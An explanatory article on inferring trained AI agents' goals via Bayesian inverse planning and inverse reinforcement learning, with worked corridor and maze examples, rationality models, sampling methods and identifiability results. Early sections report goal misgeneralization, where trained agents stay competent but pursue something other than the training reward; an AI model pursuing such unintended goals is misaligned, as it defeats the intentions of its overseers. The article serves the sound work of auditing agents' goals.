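# Inferring the goals of trained AI agents with Bayesian inverse planning and inverse reinforcement learning

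## The problem: reading a goal from a trained agent's behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring an agent's goal from a record of its behaviour. The inferred goal is expressed as a reward function, which assigns a number to each thing the agent might do. Bayesian inverse planning approaches the same problem using probability. An investigator lists candidate goals, calculates how likely a planner with each goal would be to act as the agent did, and uses these likelihoods to compute a probability for each candidate. Researchers developed both approaches mainly to infer people's goals.

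A trained agent is a policy, usually a neural network, that a learning algorithm has adjusted to earn more of some reward. Although somebody chose that reward, the agent's goal may still need to be inferred from its behaviour, because a reward shapes an agent only through the situations that come up in training. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained networks on simple video games and found agents that stayed skilful in altered levels but headed for the wrong thing, so the training reward did not describe what they were doing.

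### A small maze

In a simple example, an agent is in the bottom left cell of a three-by-three grid, and a red cross is in the top right cell. The *state* is everything about the situation that matters for what happens next, which here is the positions of the agent and the cross. The agent has four *actions*: up, down, left and right. A *transition function* gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and the action. This grid is deterministic, so a move always takes the agent one cell in the chosen direction, or leaves it in place if the outer wall is in the way.

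The agent receives a *reward* of +1 for reaching the cross, which ends the episode, and −0.1 for every other move. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) used the same reward to train small networks in 8×8 mazes.

A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state. An agent that follows a policy leaves behind a *trajectory*, the sequence of states it passed through and actions it took. The *return* of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards shrunk by a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1, so that a reward t moves away counts for γᵗ of its face value. Take γ = 0.9. The shortest routes to the cross need four moves, and their return is

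−0.1 − 0.09 − 0.081 + 0.729 = 0.458.

A route with one step away from the cross takes six moves and has a return of only 0.181. An agent that maximises its return therefore takes one of the six shortest routes, but has no reason to prefer any one of them.

### From reward to policy, and back again

States, actions, transitions, reward and discount factor together make up a *Markov decision process*, the standard setting for both reinforcement learning and its inverse. The forward problem is to find the policy with the highest expected return for a given reward. In a maze this small one can solve it by working backwards from the cross. Write V(s) for the best expected return available from state s. Then

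V(s) = max over a of [ r(s,a) + γ Σ p(s′|s,a) V(s′) ],

where r(s,a) is the reward for action a in state s, p(s′|s,a) is the probability that s′ comes next, and the sum runs over all possible next states. A cell beside the cross has value 1. A cell two moves away has value −0.1 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.8, a cell three moves away 0.62, and the starting cell 0.458, as before.

The quantity in square brackets is the value of a single action, usually written Q(s,a). From the start, going up or right has a value of 0.458, while pushing against the wall has a value of 0.312, because it uses up a move and gains nothing. Most of the information in what follows comes from gaps like this one. The larger the gap, the more surprising it is when an agent whose goal is the cross takes the worse action.

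Rawat and Rust (2026) survey the field and its counterpart in economics in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, and explain why the forward problem is well behaved. With a discount factor below one, the equation for V has exactly one solution, so the reward determines the values, and the values determine the best actions, except where actions tie. In large problems there are too many states to list, so reinforcement learning algorithms approximate the solution by trial and error. A trained agent is the product of such an approximation, which is one reason not to expect it to be optimal.

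The inverse problem is to infer the reward from the policy, or from a sample of trajectories. More than one reward can explain the same behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, including the one that takes the agent to the cross. Multiplying all the rewards in the maze by ten also leaves every decision unchanged.

These cases cause little trouble, since few people would accept "it wants nothing" as an explanation of an agent that reliably walks to a cross. It is harder to rule out a reward that gives +1 for reaching the top right cell, wherever the cross is. As long as the cross is in that cell, every trajectory has the same return under this reward as under one that gives +1 for reaching the cross, so watching more episodes can't show which reward fits the agent. To distinguish them, an investigator has to move the cross.

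Moving the cross may take the agent *out of distribution*, that is, into a situation unlike those generated in training. If the cross was always in the top right cell during training, a maze with the cross at bottom right is out of distribution. It is also the first maze in which different moves are best under the two rewards. The training reward still defines a best action there, but the agent was never trained on such a maze, so nothing has pushed it towards that action.

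### Where the tools came from

*Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (Russell, 1998) posed the inverse problem for machine learning, and *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) offered three algorithms for it. Two of them require the whole policy to be known, and the third uses a finite set of trajectories. All three assume that the observed behaviour is optimal. Ng and Russell noted that many rewards would fit any given policy, so they chose one that separates the observed policy as widely as possible from the alternatives.

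According to Rawat and Rust, researchers first developed inverse reinforcement learning to model how humans and animals learn, and to supply rewards for artificial agents when designers could not write a suitable one by hand. For example, it is hard to define numerically how well an egg has been scrambled. By then, economists had been estimating preferences from sequences of choices for more than a decade, under the name "dynamic discrete choice". The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of also concerns people. It inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips, and the routes recommended using those preferences were 16 to 24% better on the project's own measure of quality.

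Researchers in this field call the observed agent the "expert", a term that comes from work on robots that learn from skilled demonstrators. They use it regardless of how good the agent's behaviour is.

Inverse planning came from psychology, where it was used to study how people infer each other's goals. In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) showed 16 participants animations of a dot moving through a simple maze with three marked goals, A, B and C. The animation stopped partway, and the participants rated how likely each goal was. The researchers compared these ratings with the probabilities from a model that infers the goal from the dot's route by assuming the dot plans fairly efficiently.

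In one pair of mazes, the dot takes the same path around the end of a wall and then turns towards B, but in one maze the wall has a gap that would have given a shorter way to B. Participants who saw the gap gave B a much lower probability while the dot was still on its way round, because a dot bound for B would have gone through the gap.

The best model allowed the dot to change its goal along the way, and its predictions correlated with the ratings at 0.97. A model with one fixed goal reached 0.82. But a crude rule, which chose the goal using only the direction of the dot's latest move, reached 0.96, because the models' predictions agreed on most trials and differed on only a few, such as those with the gap. The experimenters also designed the paths and scored the models by their agreement with the participants. The study is good evidence that people attribute goals in roughly this way,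 but it did not test whether the attributions are correct, for people or for anything else.

### What changes when the agent is a trained network

Much of the difficulty with human subjects comes from what the investigator cannot see. Steinhardt and Evans point out in an essay on the AI Alignment Forum that records of human behaviour often don't show which actions were available, or even which action the person took. The records also tend to be short snapshots of many people, which makes it hard to learn about long-term plans. People's beliefs are hidden too, so an algorithm that assumes full knowledge will mistake someone who walks to a café, unaware that it has closed, for someone who enjoys the walk.

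Most of these gaps disappear when the agent is trained in simulation. The investigator can run the simulator, so they know the transitions exactly and can log every state and action. They can also start the agent from any position, as often as needed, in mazes built for the purpose. Brown and Young trained 298 agents and ran each for 100 episodes with every possible pair from a set of 24 objects. This gave them 27,600 episodes per agent, and far more data overall than any study of human choice has collected.

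The investigator does not always have to estimate the policy from samples, because a typical policy network outputs a probability for each action that can be read directly. Language models that reason before they act are an exception. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B navigate grid mazes one move at a time. Once the model had written out its reasoning, the probability of the move it then named was close to 1, even if it might have chosen a different move on another run. They therefore had to estimate the policy by counting how often the model made each move over repeated attempts.

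The purpose of inferring a reward also differs. A roboticist who observes a human driver infers a reward to get a policy. An investigator with a trained network already has the policy, but a reward could provide a shorter description of it that also predicts what the agent will do in situations nobody has tried.

Inferring a reward from an agent's behaviour assumes that a reward describes the agent well, which training does not guarantee. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) distinguish agents, described by the function they optimise, from devices, described by a direct rule from inputs to outputs. The same system can fit both descriptions. Their example is the policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which plays at a high level even without the program's usual search. The network does no explicit lookahead, but "it is trying to win at Go" is a far simpler description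 than a list of its weights. A goal can therefore be a good description of a network that never plans. Another network may be better described by a few reflexes, but an inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) algorithm that considers only rewards will still return a reward for it. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) adapted IRL algorithms to measure how goal-directed a policy is, though so far only in small-scale experiments.

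The agent's mistakes also make its goal harder to infer. Any inference from behaviour needs a *rationality model*, an assumed rule that links a reward to the probability of each action. The usual rules come from work on people or from mathematical convenience, and a network's errors may not follow them. One of the mazes that Arghal and colleagues built contained a key that opened nothing. The language model reached its goal in almost 99% of attempts, but when it made a wrong move, that move went towards the key 75% of the time. An investigator who assumed that errors scatter evenly would be inclined to infer a mild preference for keys. That preference may be real, or the errors may only reflect training text in which keys matter, and the moves alone are not enough to tell which.

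An agent's ability is also hard to separate from its goals. The same model chose worse moves as the grids grew larger and more cluttered, and poor performance on a hard maze can look like weak interest in reaching the exit.

Knowing the agent's goal would not make it fully predictable, because its beliefs would still be hidden. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a hypothetical medical AI that has learned exactly what each of two treatments does to its patients. It then meets patients who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure constant. Bellot and colleagues construct two internal models of the disease that fit every observation equally well but lead to opposite recommendations for the new patients. The AI has the same aim under both models, so an observer who knew that aim and had the simulator still could not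 tell which treatment the AI would recommend, because the simulator does not show which model the AI holds.

### Training reward and learned goal

"The agent's reward" can mean two things. The *training reward* is the function used in training, which is on record. The *learned goal* is the reward function that best describes what the trained agent pursues, and it has to be inferred. Langosco and colleagues draw the same distinction between the intended objective and the behavioural objective. They use the term *goal misgeneralization* for cases where an agent stays competent in new situations but pursues something other than the training reward. An agent that walks straight to the empty corner after the cross moves is an example, whereas one that wanders aimlessly has lost a capability.

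The most obvious way to test an IRL method is to train an agent on a known reward, run the method on the agent's behaviour, and check whether it recovers that reward. This test can mislead because the goal the agent learned may differ from the training reward. Suppose the cross was always in the top right cell and the agent learned to go to that cell. A method that infers "top right cell" is correct about the agent but fails the test, while a method biased towards goals that involve objects passes by wrongly inferring "red cross". Recovering the training reward is evidence for a method only if we have separate grounds for thinking the agent learned that reward.

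Good performance in training does not show which of the two goals the agent has, because both would earn a perfect score there. Moving the cross and watching where the agent goes gives some evidence, at least against the alternative goals that somebody has thought of.

It also matters which training reward the inferred goal is compared with. Brown and Young trained some agents to reach one object and then trained them further to reach another. After the second stage, the agents still valued features of the first object, even when the second reward gave no credit for them. An investigator who compared the inferred goal only with the second reward would mistake a correct inference of these values for an error in the method.

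## How a probability is assigned to each candidate reward

Bayes' theorem gives the probability of a candidate reward R after an investigator has observed behaviour D:

P(R | D) = P(D | R) × P(R) / P(D).

P(R) is the *prior*, the probability that the investigator gives R before watching the agent. P(D | R) is the *likelihood*, the probability that an agent pursuing R would have behaved this way. Multiplying the two and dividing by P(D) gives the *posterior*. The division makes the posteriors for all candidates add up to one. Ramachandran and Amir introduced this approach to IRL in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007). They assumed that the agent tries to maximise its total reward and keeps to one policy, and gave the example of an agent that had learned its policy by reinforcement learning.

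### From candidate rewards to a posterior

The investigator first chooses a *reward hypothesis space*, the set of rewards the inference may consider. In the grid world of Orseau and colleagues, the space contained four rewards, one for each coloured balloon the system might be heading for. It can also be far larger, for example every way of assigning a number to each state, or every combination of weights on a few features such as "distance travelled" and "left turns". A reward outside the set has a probability of zero, and no observed behaviour can raise it.

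When the candidates are a short list of goals, the prior usually gives each the same probability. For rewards made of one number per state, Ramachandran and Amir suggested a uniform prior if the investigator knows nothing about the rewards. When most states probably don't matter, they suggested a Gaussian or Laplacian prior, which peaks at zero. For tasks with a few goal states, they suggested a prior with peaks at the high and low ends of the reward range. In a test on simulated dungeon games, they used a prior that links the rewards of similar states, since whether a door is locked should matter little once the agent has the treasure.

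A method can have an implicit prior. Ramachandran and Amir proved that Ng and Russell's algorithm, given a complete optimal policy, returns the single most probable reward under a Laplacian prior.

The investigator then solves the forward planning problem for each candidate, which gives a value Q(s,a) for every action in every state. A rationality model turns these values into action probabilities, written π(a|s) below. The likelihood is the product of the probabilities of the actions that the agent took:

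P(D | R) ∝ π(a₁|s₁) × π(a₂|s₂) × … × π(aₙ|sₙ).

The full likelihood also contains the probability of each state that followed. These probabilities depend only on the environment, so they are the same for every candidate reward and cancel, as Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024) note in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Multiplying the action probabilities is correct only if each action depends on the current state alone. For a network with memory, the state must therefore include the contents of that memory.

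Finally, the investigator multiplies each likelihood by its prior, adds up the products and divides each one by the total.

### A corridor with two exits

A corridor has seven cells in a row. The agent starts in cell 4 and can move left or right. Exit A is in cell 1 and exit B is in cell 7, and reaching either one ends the episode. The hypothesis space contains two possible goals, exit A and exit B. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, everything else gives 0, and the discount factor is 0.9.

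If the agent's goal is A, moving left from cell 4 gets it there in three moves, for a discounted reward of 0.9² = 0.81. Moving right first and then turning back takes five moves, which reduces the discounted reward to 0.9⁴ = 0.656. If the goal is B, the two values swap.

Suppose the agent is *Boltzmann-rational*, meaning it chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ(s,a)). The constant β sets how reliably the agent picks the better action. If the choice is between left and right, the agent goes left with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−β × gap)), where the gap is the value of left minus the value of right.

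| Cell | Wanted exit | Value of left | Value of right | Probability of left, β = 1 | Probability of left, β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | 0.810 | 0.656 | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| 4 | B | 0.656 | 0.810 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| 3 | A | 0.900 | 0.729 | 0.54 | 0.85 |
| 3 | B | 0.590 | 0.729 | 0.47 | 0.20 |
| 2 | A | 1.000 | 0.810 | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| 2 | B | 0 | 0.656 | 0.34 | 0.001 |

The agent takes one step left. With equal priors, the posterior for A at β = 10 is 0.82 / (0.82 + 0.18) = 0.82. At β = 1 it is only 0.54. The behaviour, hypotheses and priors are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the assumed β.

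After a second step left, the likelihood at β = 10 is 0.823 × 0.847 = 0.697 for A and 0.177 × 0.200 = 0.035 for B. The posterior for A rises to 0.95 at β = 10 and to 0.58 at β = 1. A third step takes the agent out through exit A, which raises the posterior for A above 0.999 at β = 10 but only to 0.69 at β = 1. An investigator who assumes β = 1 would therefore still give a probability of almost a third that the agent wanted B, even after watching it leave through A.

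Whether a value of β is high or low depends on the scale of the rewards. Raising the reward for arrival from 1 to 10 multiplies every difference in value by ten, which has the same effect as raising β from 1 to 10. A value of β from another experiment is therefore meaningful only if the rewards are on the same scale.

An investigator who does not know β can give it a prior too. If β = 1 and β = 10 are equally likely beforehand, observing two steps left gives A a probability of 0.80. It also raises the probability of β = 10 to 0.59, because a reliable agent is more likely to move consistently. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2025) describes two methods, one of which uses a prior on this parameter. The other first infers a distribution over the agents' policies, then derives rewards from it using only a prior on how close to optimal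 those policies are. In experiments on games between several agents, the second method did significantly better than methods that assume a particular form of behaviour.

### The rationality models and where they disagree

The Boltzmann formula is one of several models of behavior used in IRL. The most common are optimality, Boltzmann-rationality and maximal causal entropy, according to *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024).

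**Optimal.** The agent always takes one of the best actions, and chooses evenly among them if there are several. Writing A\*(s) for the set of best actions in state s,

π(a|s) = 1/|A\*(s)| if a is in A\*(s), and 0 otherwise.

In the corridor, one step left proves that the agent wants A. If the agent then steps back to the right, each goal makes one of the two moves impossible. Both likelihoods are therefore zero, so P(D) is zero and the posterior is undefined.

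**Epsilon-greedy.** The agent takes a best action with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε:

π(a|s) = (1 − ε)/|A\*(s)| if a is in A\*(s), and ε/(|A| − |A\*(s)|) otherwise,

where |A| is the number of available actions. Orseau and colleagues used this version because it lets one average over every ε from 0 to 1 exactly, instead of guessing a value. If T⁺ of the agent's T actions were best for a given goal, the average of (1 − ε)^T⁺ × ε^(T − T⁺) is one divided by (T + 1) times the number of ways to choose T⁺ items from T.

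This averaging fails in the corridor. Moves to the left are exactly as likely from an agent that wants B and errs at every step as from an agent that wants A and never errs, so the posterior stays at 0.5 however far left the agent goes. The problem is milder with the four moves of a grid world. An error there could go in any of three directions, so each time the agent repeats a move, the likelihood that it is repeating an error falls by a factor of three relative to the likelihood that it intends the move. Limiting ε to values below one half fixes the problem in the corridor, where two steps left then give A a probability of 0.875.

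An epsilon-greedy agent is as likely to make a disastrous mistake as a trivial one, whereas a Boltzmann-rational agent makes a mistake less often the more reward it would lose by it. If a move would lose an agent with goal R a lot of reward, seeing that move is therefore strong evidence against R under the Boltzmann model. Under the epsilon-greedy model, it is no stronger evidence against R than any other suboptimal move.

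**Maximum entropy over trajectories.** The models so far give probabilities to single actions. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave them to whole trajectories instead. In an environment without randomness, a trajectory ζ with return G(ζ) has probability

P(ζ) = exp(G(ζ)) / Z,

where Z is the sum of exp(G(ζ)) over all possible trajectories. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. This formula gives the most spread-out distribution that still matches the features of the observed behaviour, so it adds no preference that those features do not imply. There is no β because the scale of the reward does its work.

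Ziebart and colleagues illustrate the difference between the trajectory model and the Boltzmann model with three equally good routes from one town to another. One route splits off at the first junction, and the other two share a road until a second junction. The trajectory model gives each route a probability of one third. The Boltzmann model divides the probability at each junction, so the first route gets 50% and the other two get 25% each. The Boltzmann probabilities change on the return journey because the junctions come in a different order. An investigator using the Boltzmann model might therefore wrongly infer a preference in an agent that used the three routes equally often. An investigator using the trajectory model might make the same mistake about an agent that tossed a coin at each junction.

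**Maximum causal entropy.** The model needs a further change to handle random environments. The 2008 paper handled them approximately, by multiplying exp(G(ζ)) by the probability of each random outcome along the way. This treats the agent as if it could make good luck more likely. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) adapts an example from Ziebart's thesis in which an agent can reach a goal worth 1 by a safe path of two moves or try a shortcut. The shortcut reaches the goal half the time and otherwise ends in a state worth −100. Its expected return is −49.5, so no sensible agent that knew the odds would take it. But the lucky shortcut has a weight of ½ × exp(1) = 1.36, while the safe path has a weight of exp(γ), where γ is the discount. If γ is below about 0.31, the model predicts that the agent will usually take the shortcut and get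 lucky, although no policy can make the lucky outcome happen more than half the time.

Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, corrected this by letting each action depend only on what the agent has seen so far. The agent maximises its expected return plus a bonus of α times the entropy of its choice at each step. The solution resembles ordinary planning:

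Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ p(s′|s,a) V(s′)

V(s) = α log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/α)

π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/α).

The first sum runs over next states and the second over actions. The second line replaces the maximum in ordinary planning with a smoothed version, so researchers call the procedure *soft value iteration*. The weight α has the same role as 1/β. In the shortcut example, the model now takes the expected value before the exponential, so the −100 counts in full and the model predicts the safe path.

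Gleave and Toyer show that in environments without randomness, the causal model reduces to the trajectory model, apart from a technicality about discounting. Neither reduces to the Boltzmann formula, which uses values that assume the agent acts optimally after the current move, even though the formula also predicts errors at every later move. The values in the causal model account for the agent's future randomness and include a bonus for it.

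An even choice between two moves has an entropy of 0.69. At α = 1 and a discount of 0.9, a long series of such choices can add up to a bonus of 6.9, whereas leaving the corridor gives a reward of 1 and ends the bonus. Under the causal model, an agent that wants A and stands next to it, in cell 2, would turn back about 98% of the time, compared with 45% under the Boltzmann model with β = 1.

At settings that make the agent more reliable, the models agree on which exit is more likely but not on how sure to be:

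| Rationality model | Probability of A after one step left | After two steps left |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 1 | 1 |
| Epsilon-greedy, ε = 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Epsilon-greedy, averaged over all ε | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Boltzmann-rational, β = 1 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Boltzmann-rational, β = 10 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| Maximum causal entropy, α = 0.1 | 0.76 | 0.92 |

Some learning algorithms include an entropy bonus in training. An agent trained to convergence by one of these algorithms would follow the causal formula by construction, at least in the situations that training covered. For other trained agents, the choice of model is an assumption that needs evidence.

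### Sampling when there are too many rewards to list

P(D) is the sum of two products when there are two candidate goals, but it is an integral over every possible reward function when the reward in each state is an unknown number. Even if the reward in each of 144 states could take only ten values, there would be 10¹⁴⁴ candidates, each with its own planning problem.

Ramachandran and Amir avoided computing P(D) by using *Markov chain Monte Carlo*, a family of methods that wander through the space of candidates and visit each one in proportion to its probability. Their algorithm, PolicyWalk, starts from a random reward and finds its best policy. It then repeats the following steps:

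1. Propose a neighbouring reward, with one state's reward slightly higher or lower.
2. Compute the action values for the new reward under the current policy, which is cheap because they are a linear function of the reward.
3. If some action now beats the policy's choice, update the policy, which usually takes only a little extra planning.
4. Move to the new reward with a probability equal to its posterior divided by that of the old one, or with certainty if the new posterior is higher.

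P(D) is the same for both rewards, so it cancels in step 4. The rewards the walk visits serve as a sample from the posterior, and an investigator can average them or look at their spread.

The denominator of the Boltzmann formula, the sum of exp(βQ(s,a)) over the actions in a state, changes with the reward, so it does not cancel. Ramachandran and Amir merge it with P(D) into one constant in the posterior, while Bajgar and colleagues keep it in the likelihood. In the corridor, omitting the sum makes no difference on the first step, where it is the same under both goals. On the second step, omitting it multiplies the odds for A by 22 instead of the correct 4.2, which raises the posterior probability of A at β = 10 from 0.95 to 0.99. The error favours rewards that make the visited states valuable over rewards that explain the agent's choices in those states.

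Ramachandran and Amir first tested PolicyWalk on artificial agents in randomly generated environments of 10 to 1,000 states. Some agents had learned by Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, stopped shortly before it reached the optimal policy. Others planned only a limited number of steps ahead. For both kinds, PolicyWalk's reward estimates were closer to the true rewards than those from Ng and Russell's algorithm. These agents were close to optimal, though, as the method assumes.

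Ramachandran and Amir also proved that, with a uniform prior, the number of steps the walk needs grows only with the square of the number of states. The proof requires the largest allowed reward to shrink as the number of states grows. With β fixed, smaller rewards mean smaller differences in value between actions, so the guarantee covers only agents whose actions are nearly random under the model. Ramachandran and Amir considered the requirement harmless because the rewards can be scaled back up afterwards, but doing so does not extend the guarantee to less random agents.

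In practice the planning is the bottleneck. Bajgar and colleagues measured how long PolicyWalk took to produce one effectively independent sample. It needed 0.86 seconds in a grid of 9 cells, 9 seconds with 36 cells and 246 seconds with 144 cells. Their own method, ValueWalk, reverses the calculation by proposing action values and working out the reward that would produce them:

r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ Σ p(s′|s,a) max Q(s′,a′),

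where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. This needs one pass through the states and no planning. ValueWalk took 0.20 seconds per sample in the smallest grid and 0.77 in the largest, and both methods produced the same posterior where the researchers compared them.

That comparison used a three-by-three grid in which the goal, in the top right corner, is worth 10 and the cell between it and the start is worth −30. Given 50 steps of behaviour, the posterior concentrated around the true reward in most cells. The exception was the goal, whose reward could be positive or slightly negative. Reaching the goal ends the episode, so an agent that hurries there may like the goal or dislike being anywhere else. In the samples, the goal's reward was negative only when the rewards of other cells were negative too. A method that returned one best reward would not have shown the second explanation.

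### Matching features instead of sampling

Maximum-entropy IRL usually looks for a single reward. Ziebart and colleagues assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features, r = θ₁f₁ + θ₂f₂ + …, and look for the weights θ that make the observed trajectories most likely. The slope of the log-likelihood, which shows how to improve the weights, has a simple form:

gradient = (average feature totals in the observed trajectories) − (feature totals that the model expects under the current weights).

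Suppose the two features in the corridor are "left through A" and "left through B". The agent left through A in 90 of 100 episodes, while the model with its current weights predicts 60. The gradient for A's weight is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3, so the algorithm raises that weight, plans again and makes a new prediction. It stops when the predictions match the observed totals.

At that point the model obtains the same expected reward as the agent under any weighting of those features, including the true one. This guarantees good imitation but does not identify the goal. For example, if every episode ends at an exit, adding the same amount to both weights leaves the probabilities unchanged, so an agent that mildly likes A and dislikes B is indistinguishable from one that likes both and prefers A.

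The model's expected feature totals are hard to compute because they depend on Z, the sum over all trajectories, and the number of trajectories grows exponentially with their length. Ziebart and colleagues computed the sum without listing every trajectory. They worked backwards from the final states to find the total weight of all continuations from each state. A forward pass from the start then gives the expected number of visits to each state.

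This method scaled to GPS records of 25 taxi drivers on the road network around Pittsburgh, which has over 300,000 road segments. To save time, the researchers limited the sum to a set of reasonably good routes. On 7,403 held-out trips, the most likely route under the maximum-entropy model shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's actual route, against 77.3% for the Boltzmann model. The average log probability of a route was −6.85 under the maximum-entropy model and −7.91 under the Boltzmann model. The two rationality models therefore differed little in predicting the best route, but more in predicting how choices spread over the alternatives. These results are for human drivers and may not carry over to neural networks.

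The backward pass requires a list of states, which is not available when the agent sees images or controls a robot. Gleave and Toyer describe an alternative that uses *importance sampling*, which draws trajectories from some convenient policy and weights each one by exp(G(ζ)) divided by its probability under that policy. The weighted average of the trajectories' feature totals estimates the expected totals. The estimate is poor if the policy rarely produces high-return trajectories, so guided cost learning, which builds on this idea, keeps retraining the policy on the current reward. Adversarial IRL has the same aim and trains a second network to distinguish the agent's behaviour from the policy's.

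### Learned approximations to the posterior

These large-scale methods return one reward and no measure of uncertainty. *Variational* methods keep a posterior but restrict it to a simple family of distributions, such as normal distributions. They adjust the parameters until the distribution is as close as possible to the true posterior. This optimisation is much faster than a long random walk. On three simulated control tasks, Bajgar and colleagues report that ValueWalk took 2 to 19 hours, while a variational method called AVRIL took 1 to 5 minutes.

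AVRIL was faster but less accurate in the three-by-three grid. It keeps only one best estimate of the action values, so its posterior over rewards leaves out the uncertainty in those values. For some cells, this posterior was about four times narrower than the one obtained by sampling, and it gave extremely low probability to the true rewards of both the goal and the dangerous cell. Such a posterior is worse for auditing an agent than one that shows more uncertainty, because it would lead an investigator to confidently rule out the right answer.

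Wantlin, Zheng and Eysenbach (2026), in *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference*, train a network to do the inference. Their hypothesis space consists of goals g, each of which is a state to reach, with reward function r_g. Under the maximum-entropy model the posterior after a trajectory is

P(g | trajectory) ∝ P(g) × exp(Σ r_g(s,a) − log Z_g).

Z_g is the sum over trajectories for goal g, and it is large when the goal is easy to reach. Subtracting its logarithm prevents the inference from favouring a state merely because most routes pass through it. For example, an agent leaving a building spends time in the hallway whichever exit it is heading for. Wantlin and colleagues prove that an earlier method, which infers rewards from the states an agent visits but does not correct for Z_g, can mistake one reward-maximising policy for another.

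They do not compute Z_g either. They first train a policy to reach many different goals, without any demonstrations. They then run this policy on randomly chosen goals and train a second network to predict the goal from the trajectory. Hard-to-reach goals produce different trajectories from easy ones, and the second network learns this from examples. It combines a separate estimate for each state and action, which worked better in every environment tested than reading the whole trajectory at once. The trained network produces a posterior for a new trajectory in a single pass. Researchers call this *amortised* inference, because the computation done in training is reused for every later trajectory.

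Wantlin and colleagues tested the method on trained agents in simulated robot tasks, with 2,000 goals for each environment. Their imitating agent obtained a larger share of the observed agent's reward than the other methods they tried. This score measures imitation, which can succeed even when the inferred goal is slightly wrong. They also observed agents trained to make a four-legged robot run, jump or flip, tasks whose rewards contain no goal state. After they added the body's position and velocity to the description of a goal, their method again imitated the agents better than the competing methods. In those cases the inferred state was a useful summary of the behaviour, but it was not the training reward.

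With amortised inference, the trained policy also serves as the rationality model. The second network is trained only on trajectories of that policy pursuing each goal, so its posterior is correct for an observed agent that behaves the same way. If the agent behaves differently, the investigator has no β to adjust and would have to retrain the network on trajectories from a policy that behaves like the agent.

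## Mathematical results on what perfect data can reveal

Even if an investigator knows an agent's policy exactly in every state and has the right rationality model, several rewards can fit the policy equally well. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) calls the reward *partially identifiable* in this case and works out which rewards remain under each of the standard rationality models. Two rewards that predict the same policy always have the same likelihood, so further observation doesn't change the prior odds between them.

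### Changes to a reward that leave behaviour the same

An example world has two states, X and Y. In either state the agent can stay or switch, the discount factor is 0.9, and the task never ends. Under the *income* reward, every move that ends in Y earns 1 and every other move earns 0. An agent pursuing this reward goes to Y and stays there.

Now give each state a number Φ, its *potential*, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. With Φ(X) = 0 and Φ(Y) = 20, this produces a different reward, the *bonus* reward:

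| Move | Income reward | Added term | Bonus reward | Action value, income | Action value, bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in X | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| X to Y | 1 | 18 | 19 | 10 | 10 |
| Stay in Y | 1 | −2 | −1 | 10 | −10 |
| Y to X | 0 | −20 | −20 | 9 | −11 |

An optimal or Boltzmann-rational agent behaves the same way under both rewards, because in both states the better action beats the worse one by exactly 1 under either reward. This holds even though the agent gains 1 for each step it stays in Y under the income reward and loses 1 under the bonus reward.

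This works because the added terms cancel along any trajectory:

γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = −Φ(s₀).

*Potential shaping* changes the rewards along the agent's path, but these changes cancel except for the potential of the starting state, which the agent cannot change. Adding the same constant to every reward is a special case in which all states have the same potential. If the task can end, terminal states must have zero potential, and adding a constant to every reward then affects how long the agent wants the episode to last.

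*Positive scaling*, which multiplies every reward by the same positive number, also leaves the best actions unchanged.

*Redistribution over next states* applies when an action has a random outcome. Suppose a button opens a left or a right door with equal probability, and either outcome ends the episode. One agent gets a reward of 2 if the left door opens, and another gets 2 if the right door opens. Pressing the button gives both an average reward of 1, so both prefer it to a certain reward of 0.5. An observer cannot tell from their behaviour in this environment which door either agent wants. Transitions that never happen can likewise have any reward without affecting behaviour. This ambiguity disappears if the hypothesis space contains only rewards that depend on the current state and action, because the reward then cannot vary with the next state.

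### What each rationality model leaves open

Skalse and colleagues proved that a Boltzmann-rational policy with known β determines the reward up to potential shaping and redistribution. The same is true of a maximum causal entropy policy. An optimal policy reveals much less, even if the agent sometimes takes every action that ties for best:

| Change to the reward | Optimal policy | Boltzmann-rational or maximum causal entropy policy, β known |
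|---|---|---|
| Potential shaping | Undetectable | Undetectable |
| Redistribution over next states | Undetectable | Undetectable |
| Positive scaling | Undetectable | Detectable |
| Making inferior actions more or less bad | Undetectable | Detectable |

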